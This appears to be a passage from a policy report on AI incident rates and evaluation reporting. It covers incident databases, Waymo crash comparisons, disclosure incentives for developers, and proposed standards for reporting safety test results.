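Incident counts also depend on what the database treats as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each describing a single suicide. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two of the 2025 entries account for almost all of the increase in instances, and one of those describes OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show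 signs of suicidal thoughts.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because many of its entries repeat each other. For the same question, it had 77 matching entries from 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies stricter rules to incidents involving AI agents. It merges reports of the same event, requires a supporting quotation from a source, and separates actual harm from harm that someone showed was possible. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. The table sorts the registry's 487 records by how each event became public.

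| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Actual harm occurred in 184 of the records, or 38%. If researchers reported another 200 weaknesses that had caused no harm, that share would fall to 27%, although agents would be no safer. The registry also counts each event or campaign as one record, whether it had one victim or thousands.

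### Three denominators for AI in medicine

Choosing a denominator is especially hard in hospitals, where AI may be used at many points in one patient's care. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) discusses three candidates. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with the help of AI. The software produces 200,000 outputs, clinicians respond to 4,000 of its recommendations, and ten patients are harmed.

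| Denominator | Rate in this example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of the model, seen or unseen | 0.005% | Most outputs stay in the background, and hospitals cannot trace which one contributed to a harm |
| Every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation | 0.25% | Most patient records do not mark these decisions, though better logging could |
| Every patient encounter in which AI is active | 1% | An encounter counts in full even if the AI played a trivial part |

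A rate per output is easy to lower without preventing any harm. If the software recalculated each patient's risk score twice as often, this rate would halve even though the same ten patients were harmed. A rate per encounter avoids this problem, but a hospital could still lower it by switching on a minor AI tool for thousands of healthy patients.

Santoro argues that each denominator also implies a view of who is responsible. A rate per output suggests that the company that built the model is responsible, and a rate per decision suggests that the clinician and the software share responsibility. A rate per encounter suits a hospital that is responsible for everything that happens to its patients. Whichever denominator regulators choose, Santoro wants them to require separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group.

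### Whether the system caused the harm

None of these rates measures how many harms the AI caused. The ten patients were harmed while a hospital was using AI, but some might have been harmed anyway. Suppose that 14 of 1,000 similar patients are harmed in a hospital without AI. All ten cases in the first hospital would still count as incidents involving AI, even though the AI may have prevented four others. Estimating the AI's effect requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

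Individual incidents can be just as hard to attribute. Kumar and colleagues record whether an agent acted by itself, was attacked, or gave advice that a person acted on. They mark this judgement as debatable in 113 of the 487 records.

The company involved often writes the only detailed account of an incident. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes involving automated cars from the operators' descriptions. In 26 of the crashes, separate data on which parts of the vehicles touched indicated that the automated car had hit the other one. The model classified only seven of these that way. Jang concludes that its answers reflected the operators' framing, even though it was instructed to consider only the points of contact.

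### Classifying trends instead of estimating rates

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for estimating rates that nobody can measure precisely. An analyst first writes a narrow question of the form "Among these people or systems, in this situation, how many harmful events occur per year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The estimates may come from an authoritative source, several partial sources combined, or experts. If experts cannot narrow the range to within a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

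The two trends place the question in one of four classes, or leave it unclassifiable.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling |

A trend is often easier to estimate than a level. If a database captures 5% of harms in each of two years, the missing 95% does not affect the percentage change. But the estimated trend will be wrong if reporting improves between the two years, as it did in the chatbot example.

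In their worked case, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had 4 million conversations seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded harmfully in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The number of harmful responses therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, while the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates fall in the "mitigating" class despite the rise in total harmful responses. Allowing for uncertainty, their model gives that class a probability of 59%, with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

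The estimated fall per conversation depends heavily on the assumption that failure rates on OpenAI's mental-health tests apply to real use. Those tests were deliberately hard, so real failure rates were probably much lower than 60%, and improvement on the tests may not have carried over fully to real use. The estimate also counts outputs, not how many people were hurt.

Trends in deliberate misuse are even harder to classify. Mengesha and colleagues could not do so for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

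### Crashes per million miles

Driverless cars have the best-developed incident rates of any AI system. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. One company, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) combined the two sources in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Their study covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The table gives crashes per million miles, counting only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police.

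| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes, so it means very little. The overall figure is more reliable, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75% lower. It also holds after standardisation by city: if human drivers had divided their driving among the four cities in the same proportions as Waymo, their rate would have been about 3.8, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower.

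These figures required a lot of matching, most importantly of reporting thresholds. During the study period, companies had to report even very minor contact, but drivers in California and Texas generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above $1,000. About half of all crashes in the US go unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them.

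Driverless Waymo cars account for 372 of those 736 crashes. The next table shows how the threshold changes the company's crash rate.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that met the study's other criteria | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Dividing all 372 crashes by Waymo's mileage and comparing the result with police figures would make the cars look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to avoid biasing the comparison in Waymo's favor.

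Comparisons also need to account for road type. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures. They could not adjust for speed limits because neither group's mileage is available by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from driving on slower streets.

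A fair comparison also has to separate supervised from driverless operation. Waymo had 89 crashes that were likely or possibly reportable, 25 of them with a human supervisor in the car. Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so including those 25 would count the crashes without their miles and raise the rate from 1.28 to about 1.8. A good record under supervision is also weak evidence about driverless operation, because the supervisor may have prevented crashes. For this reason, Chen and Shladover's 2024 study of San Francisco, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), treated supervised cars, driverless Waymo cars, driverless Cruise cars and Uber drivers as four populations.

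Driverless cars can be empty, which further complicates comparisons of injury rates. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars. In Jang's data on severe crashes, which cover several companies, someone was injured in 14% of crashes involving empty automated cars, 44% of those involving occupied automated cars, and 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human driving. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but the reduction due to empty cars does not come from better driving.

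Earlier studies used other methods and also favoured Waymo. Jang summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons led by Kristofer Kusano of Waymo. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes, and the second extended the work to 56.7 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* also describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Police reports, insurance claims and crash descriptions have different weaknesses, so any one weakness is unlikely to explain why the results agree. But all the studies depend on Waymo for the mileage.

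Waymo's 50 million miles provide little evidence about whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as those drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of also having none.

In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) offer 15 recommendations for studies of this kind. The working group included people from Waymo, its then competitor Cruise, insurers and universities. The recommendations include matching both crash definitions and exposure, choosing assumptions that understate the automated system's safety when in doubt, and describing the deployment precisely. Scanlon and colleagues also warn against inferring a low rate of severe crashes from a low rate of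 minor ones, because the two often have different causes.

### Do cars have a denominator problem?

Santoro writes that for autonomous vehicles the denominator problem "largely does not exist", because regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies. The first half of this claim is partly right, since the mile is a widely accepted unit, cars record it automatically, and human drivers provide a baseline. Hospitals and chatbot companies have no equally good unit or baseline.

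IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies in the US must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. In 2023, Cruise had 38 driverless crashes that met the IIHS standard and Waymo had 16. Without Cruise's mileage, outsiders can't tell from these figures which cars were safer. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

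Companies record driverless cars differently in the federal data. Waymo enters "none" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that counting only the "none" entries gives 456 driverless incidents for 2021 to 2024, of which 455 were Waymo's. An analyst could easily present that result as a finding about the whole industry.

California has another widely used measure, the disengagement report. Companies testing automated cars there have reported their test mileage and how often the automation disengaged, which together give a rate. However, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state did not design the reports for comparing companies. Companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so one that tests on difficult streets may report more disengagements than one that stays on quiet roads,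 even if its cars drive better.

Researchers can sometimes work around missing mileage data. Jang compares how often automated cars rear-end other vehicles with how often they are rear-ended, using the second number as a stand-in for exposure. The ratio is one for human drivers and about 0.12 for automated cars. It stays low (0.14) when Jang leaves out the dominant operator, although the interval then runs from zero to 0.45. The method assumes that automated cars do not make other vehicles more likely to hit them, for example by braking abruptly, and it cannot show how often automated cars crash.

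### Why disclosed incidents cannot rank developers

AI developers' own disclosures lack even the partial denominators that exist for cars. Their incident counts can also rise without any change in the models or events. Anthropic added three incidents to its count when it reviewed its old test records in July 2026.

The next table compares two invented developers whose agents sometimes reach real outside systems during tests.

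| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Incidents that occur | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents that the developer finds | 9 | 4 |
| Incidents that it discloses | 9 | 2 |

Developer B's agents cause incidents four times as often per run as Developer A's, but Developer A discloses more than four times as many incidents because it tests more, searches its records more thoroughly and publishes everything it finds. Knowing the number of runs would correct only for the difference in the amount of testing. Readers would also need to know how dangerous the tests were, since an agent without an internet connection has few chances to reach anyone outside the test.

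Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that their registry's counts "track who publishes". They write that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, and that safeguards that work rarely produce a report. The registry's largest source is a single independent research site, so the products its researchers choose to examine will appear more often. Kumar and colleagues say the counts cannot be used to rank vendors. They recommend using the registry to find kinds of failure that existing tests leave out, such as the 92 cases with no attacker.

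### When disclosure counts against the developer

Ranking developers by disclosed incidents would also make the data worse. Developer A would come last with nine, and the easiest way to improve its rank would be to stop looking for incidents. If it found and disclosed only one of its ten incidents, it would move ahead of B without making any agent safer, and everyone else would be unable to learn from the other nine.

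*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It distinguishes two goals, learning from incidents and holding people accountable for them, and finds that few systems pursue both because the goals call for different designs. Fines, for example, hold people accountable but give them a good reason not to volunteer reports.

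Ignoring disclosed harm altogether would be unfair to its victims, and a company should not escape responsibility for negligence by disclosing it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems. One could let developers share information voluntarily, while another could take complaints from the public and lead to audits. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians.

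Reports from many sources can also make a count more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems. An analyst can use that rate to estimate that 910 reports represent about 1,000 collisions. Kumar and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many agent incidents they missed, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample.

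### Which reporting duties are in force

Legal duties can reduce differences in willingness to disclose incidents, but current duties cover few systems. The table lists the main rules relevant to the incidents discussed here.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | In force |
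| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's frontier AI law | A few large developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few large developers | Similar events | From 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of AI services | Illegal content | In force since 2023 |
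| US Standing General Order | Companies operating automated vehicles | Crashes | In force since 2021, with a higher damage threshold since June 2025 |

In April 2026, Santoro expected the EU AI Act's incident-reporting provisions to take effect that August. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duty to report incidents with these systems will probably have little practical effect before those dates. The postponement does not cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

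Wei and Heim count China's rules as incident reporting, but Mengesha and colleagues do not. They differ partly over definitions, since content can be illegal without having harmed anybody.

Even full compliance with reporting laws would leave outsiders with little to compare. According to Mengesha and colleagues, reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them, and the laws in California and New York do not require public disclosure. The EU requires some providers to monitor their systems after release but does not specify how to analyse the data. Reports on cars are public, and Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators also require mileage by month and location, with separate totals for supervised and driverless operation.

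## What a report has to state

A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester obtained it, just as a crash count is hard to interpret without mileage. Developers could supply most of this information in a few lines. Several groups have proposed standard ways to report it, and researchers have checked how much of it developers already publish.

### What the main proposals ask for

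The proposals differ in which tests they cover and who is supposed to use them:

- McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a checklist of 28 items for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers can use it to write a model report, and outsiders can use it to see what a report leaves out.
- Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, offer a template for anyone who audits an AI model. It concentrates on the circumstances of a test, such as who the testers were and who paid them.
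- Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a short summary that developers would publish wherever people get the model.
- Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, present a separate project with a confusingly similar name. Their software collects published results and flags what is missing from each one. Researchers can look up the technical settings, while policymakers get a summary in plain language.
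- ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, gives minimum principles for all evaluators, including developers, government agencies and independent researchers.

The next table is based on the main checklist or template in each proposal.

| Information | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| What the test is meant to measure | All five |
| How the tester set up and scored the test | All five |
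| Who ran the test | All except STREAM |
| Margin of error | STREAM and ISED |
| Whether safeguards were on | STREAM and Audit Cards |
| How to dispute a result | Audit Cards and EvalCards |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | STREAM only |
| How long the developer had to study the results before release | STREAM only |
| How the testers were chosen and paid | Audit Cards only |
| Whether the test used text, images or sound | EvalCards only |
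| Whether another organisation got a different score | Evaluation Cards only |
| Whether the right answers depend on the date or place | ISED only |

The items that only STREAM includes help readers check a decision to release a model. Suppose a developer concludes that its chatbot cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Unless the developer also states which score would have led to the opposite conclusion, readers can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

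A complete report can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests. Staufer and colleagues likewise give a report full marks for openness if it admits that nobody reviewed the work and explains why.

The US standards agency NIST is writing voluntary guidance for people who run automated benchmark tests. The guidance has three parts, one of which covers analysing and reporting results. NIST announced a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes, was still working from that draft when it published its own guide in July.

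In November NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

The most detailed guidance leaves out many of the figures that readers compare most often. STREAM does not cover red teaming. The NAAIMES guide excludes red teaming, refusal tests, and tests of how a model tends to behave. NIST's January draft focuses on capabilities, and a comment from Princeton urged the agency to widen the draft's scope. A developer that publishes an attack success rate therefore has only the more general proposals to follow.

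### How much developers and testers report

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. They gave each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what was tested and 1.15 for explaining how. They averaged 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. Three of the 20 reports gave minimal information on that last topic, and the rest gave none. Scores also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across all topics.

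Reed and colleagues used STREAM in the October 2025 check mentioned earlier, which covered the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released that spring. Of 23 items, eight were fully met in at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met in any.

Each company did something well that the others could copy. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, Anthropic gave a danger threshold for each test, and OpenAI clearly explained how it had made one biology test harder. But none of the three gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have proved its conclusions wrong. For one private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

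The o3 report also shows how a small omission can mislead readers. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have thought the newer model was no better at virology. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, but OpenAI did not warn that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

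Reed and colleagues chose three of the more detailed reports available, so other companies probably did worse. The reports are from early 2025, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues published a much larger audit. They collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their software traces each score to the exact part of a benchmark that produced it. For example, a 99.4% score for GPT-5 on "MATH" is actually its accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-question version, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

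A check of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic facts needed to rerun the test. The required facts were the temperature and the maximum response length, plus the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run for agent tests. The maximum length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. No agent test in the collection had a plan or limits on record.

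Developers reported fewer of the basic facts than outside testers did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection held results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic facts on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These percentages describe the records that Reuel and colleagues collected, partly by copying public leaderboards. A setting that a developer published only in an appendix may therefore count as missing. But a reader who has to search several documents for the temperature usually won't find it either. Dhar and colleagues had this trouble with three models, and often had to consult other papers to learn which metric a developer had used.

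### How Evaluation Cards flags scores that may not be comparable

When the collection contains two or more reports of the same model on the same benchmark and metric, the software compares the scores and the test settings. If the scores differ by more than 5%, it flags them and lists the settings that differ, such as the temperature or the number of worked examples in the prompt.

The threshold is the same for every test and doesn't account for chance. Suppose two testers run a model with a true score of 80% on different samples of 100 questions. If the threshold means five percentage points, the software has about a one-in-three chance of flagging the results, even if the testers did everything else the same way. With 5,000 questions each, a gap of four points would be far too large to be due to chance, but the software would not flag it. A flag is a reason to check the settings, but two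 scores aren't necessarily comparable just because the software didn't flag them.

The software can also check very few results, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had only one reporting party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups, and their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of these (52%). Across all pairs with more than one reporting party, the figure was only 7.2%, so 52% is not a general rate of disagreement.

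### Rewriting a misleading comparison

Suppose a buyer finds this row in an invented table of chatbots:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 2% | 9% |

Developer A seems to be more than four times as safe. Before believing that, the buyer would need to know:

- Did both developers test the product that customers use, with its filters on?
- What were the attackers trying to get, and who chose those goals?
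- How many goals were there, and how many tries did each one get?
- Who or what judged the responses, and how often was the judge wrong?
- How often did each chatbot refuse harmless requests?
- Who ran each test, who paid for it, and when did it take place?

Suppose both developers answer. The row can now become a proper entry:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| What was tested | Chat app, June 2026 version, filters on | Model through the API, July 2026 version, no filters |
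| Goals | 500 kinds of fraud, chosen by A | 200 kinds of fraud and hacking, chosen by a contractor |
| Tester | A's own staff | The contractor, paid by B |
| Grader | An AI model; people disagreed with 4 of the 100 verdicts they checked | Two people, who agreed on 94% of responses |
| Goals achieved on the first try | 10 of 500, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.1% to 3.6%) | 4 of 200, or 2.0% (0.8% to 5.0%) |
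| Goals achieved within ten tries | Not measured | 18 of 200, or 9.0% (5.8% to 13.8%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 18 of 300, or 6.0% (3.8% to 9.3%) | Not measured |

The original row compared one system's result after one try with the other's after ten. On the first try, both systems failed on 2% of their goals. The entry still needs a note such as "These results do not show which system is safer, because the developers used different goals and graders, and only A had its filters on. They also do not show how often either system fails in real use."

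To compare the safety of two products, somebody has to test both in the same way. Suppose an outside tester takes 1,000 new fraud goals, allows ten tries at each, and tests both products with the filters that customers get. A's product fails on 60 goals and B's on 85. The tester also has people check the grader on both products and finds similar error rates. The entry could then read: "B's product failed on 2.5 percentage points more of these fraud goals than A's within ten tries (95% interval 0.2 to 4.8 points)." The test supports this claim, which is narrower than "A is safer".

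### Rules for comparative claims

A report that compares AI systems should state what type of safety claim it makes. "A is safer than B" could mean that A is harder to break, that its model has less knowledge about weapons, that it fails less often in ordinary use, or that it has hurt fewer people. A different kind of evidence supports each of these claims. ISED also asks evaluators to state whether a test represents typical users, specialists or people with bad intentions.

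A report should list inputs, outputs and outcomes separately. If a single score combines red-teaming hours with failure rates, a developer can raise it by paying for more hours, even if its chatbot fails just as often. Averaging different outputs can also hide large differences between them. Dhar and colleagues found that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, reported its safety as a single average of 80.6 across six sets of tests. The model might have scored about 81 on all six, or nearly 97 on five and zero on the other.

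When testers replace a test, they should keep running the old test alongside the new one for a while. Otherwise, nobody can separate a change in the chatbot from a change in the test. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of the goals in January. The tester then writes harder goals, and in June the next version of the chatbot fails on 8% of them, which looks worse. But if the tester also runs the January chatbot on the new goals and it fails on 14%, and runs the June chatbot on the old goals and it fails on 3%, the newer chatbot is better on both tests.

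Developers should publish results for every model and version they tested, because publishing only the best result makes a product look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot on 200 independent prompts each, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. There is about a 70% chance that at least one version will score 2.5% or less by luck. If the developer releases that version and publishes only its score, readers will think it fails at most half as often as it does. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have done similar things with capability tests, including comparing their models with outdated scores from competitors.

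A report that compares two scores has to state an interval for the difference between them as well as one for each score. ISED gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for that four-point difference runs from about minus 6 to plus 14. NIST has published more precise methods for calculating such uncertainty and tried them on results from 22 models.

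If two figures are not comparable, the author should say so beside the figures and preferably put them in separate tables. Most people who see 2% next to 9% will compare them, even if there is a footnote. "Not measured" and "not comparable" are also useful entries, because testers can use them to decide what to do next.

### Objections to standard reporting

If a tester publishes exactly how it defeated a chatbot's safeguards, anybody can repeat the attack. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that body. ISED suggests three levels of disclosure: a general description for the public, more detail for trusted institutions, and the full findings for the developer that has to fix the problem.

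This arrangement depends on the outside body having the time, skill and independence to check the work, and only part of a report needs it. An attacker would gain little from knowing the number of tries, the date, the type of grader, the temperature or the response length. Reuel and colleagues found the last two missing most often, and security cannot explain most of the gaps they found.

Published tests can also leak into training data, which makes a model's later scores too high. Reed and colleagues reply that a single sample question gives readers a good idea of the test and carries little risk. If a developer wants to publish more, ISED recommends keeping part of the test secret and comparing a model's scores on the secret and published parts. But developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED thinks testers must withhold a large proportion of the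 questions to reduce the risk substantially.

Another option is for a public body to hold the questions and run the tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a US scheme, launched in July 2026, that tests all models on secret data with the same metrics. The scheme could become a good template for safety tests, although it starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety and accepts few outside models at first. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results.

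The extra work may be too much for small developers. Dhar and colleagues share this concern and say reporting standards should not force developers to run expensive new tests. They want templates and finished examples, and suggest software that drafts a report from existing documents. Reuel and colleagues go further by collecting most of the information automatically, so developers don't have to fill in another form. ISED would require less for lower-risk systems.

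These proposals would reduce the work of writing a report, but not of gathering good evidence. Software can't extract an error rate for a grader that nobody checked. A small developer may have to pay people to read several hundred responses, and it might reasonably publish "grader not checked" instead, so that readers at least know about the weakness. Recording the temperature or the number of tries takes almost no effort, since the tester has to choose them anyway.

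A standard might also keep everyone using a poor measure. If every developer had to publish a refusal rate on the same 400 prompts, a better test might never replace them. ISED warns that rigid rules could encourage gaming and limit innovation. NAAIMES makes the related point that automated tests can push evaluators towards what a machine can score easily and away from what they want to know.

This objection is much weaker against a rule about describing the test than against one that fixes the test, because a developer that has to state how many tries it allowed can still allow one or a hundred. STREAM, a standard of this kind, describes itself as "version 1" because it is expected to be revised. But better descriptions only reveal that two figures are not comparable. To get comparable figures, developers or outside testers also have to run at least one test in common, and they will need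 to replace it regularly.

It is also uncertain how much any of these formats helps readers. Reuel and colleagues interviewed only 12 people, who were generally positive about Evaluation Cards. Dhar and colleagues say the usefulness of their own format is not yet established. A fair trial would give some buyers the row with 2% and 9% and others the full entry, then count how many in each group wrongly conclude that A is safer.

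### What the law requires developers to publish

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code requires developers to show that their evaluations are sound (internal validity), that the results apply outside the test (external validity) and that somebody else can repeat the evaluations (reproducibility).

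Those requirements would improve each developer's figures, but they don't make developers use the same test. Most of the evidence also stays out of public view, because developers who sign the code send their full model reports to the EU AI Office and have to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe a test, a number of tries or a scoring rule, so two developers can both comply and still publish figures that can't be compared. The requirement covers only catastrophic risks, so a developer does not have to publish how often its chatbot helps with ordinary fraud or responds badly to a user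 in crisis. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.
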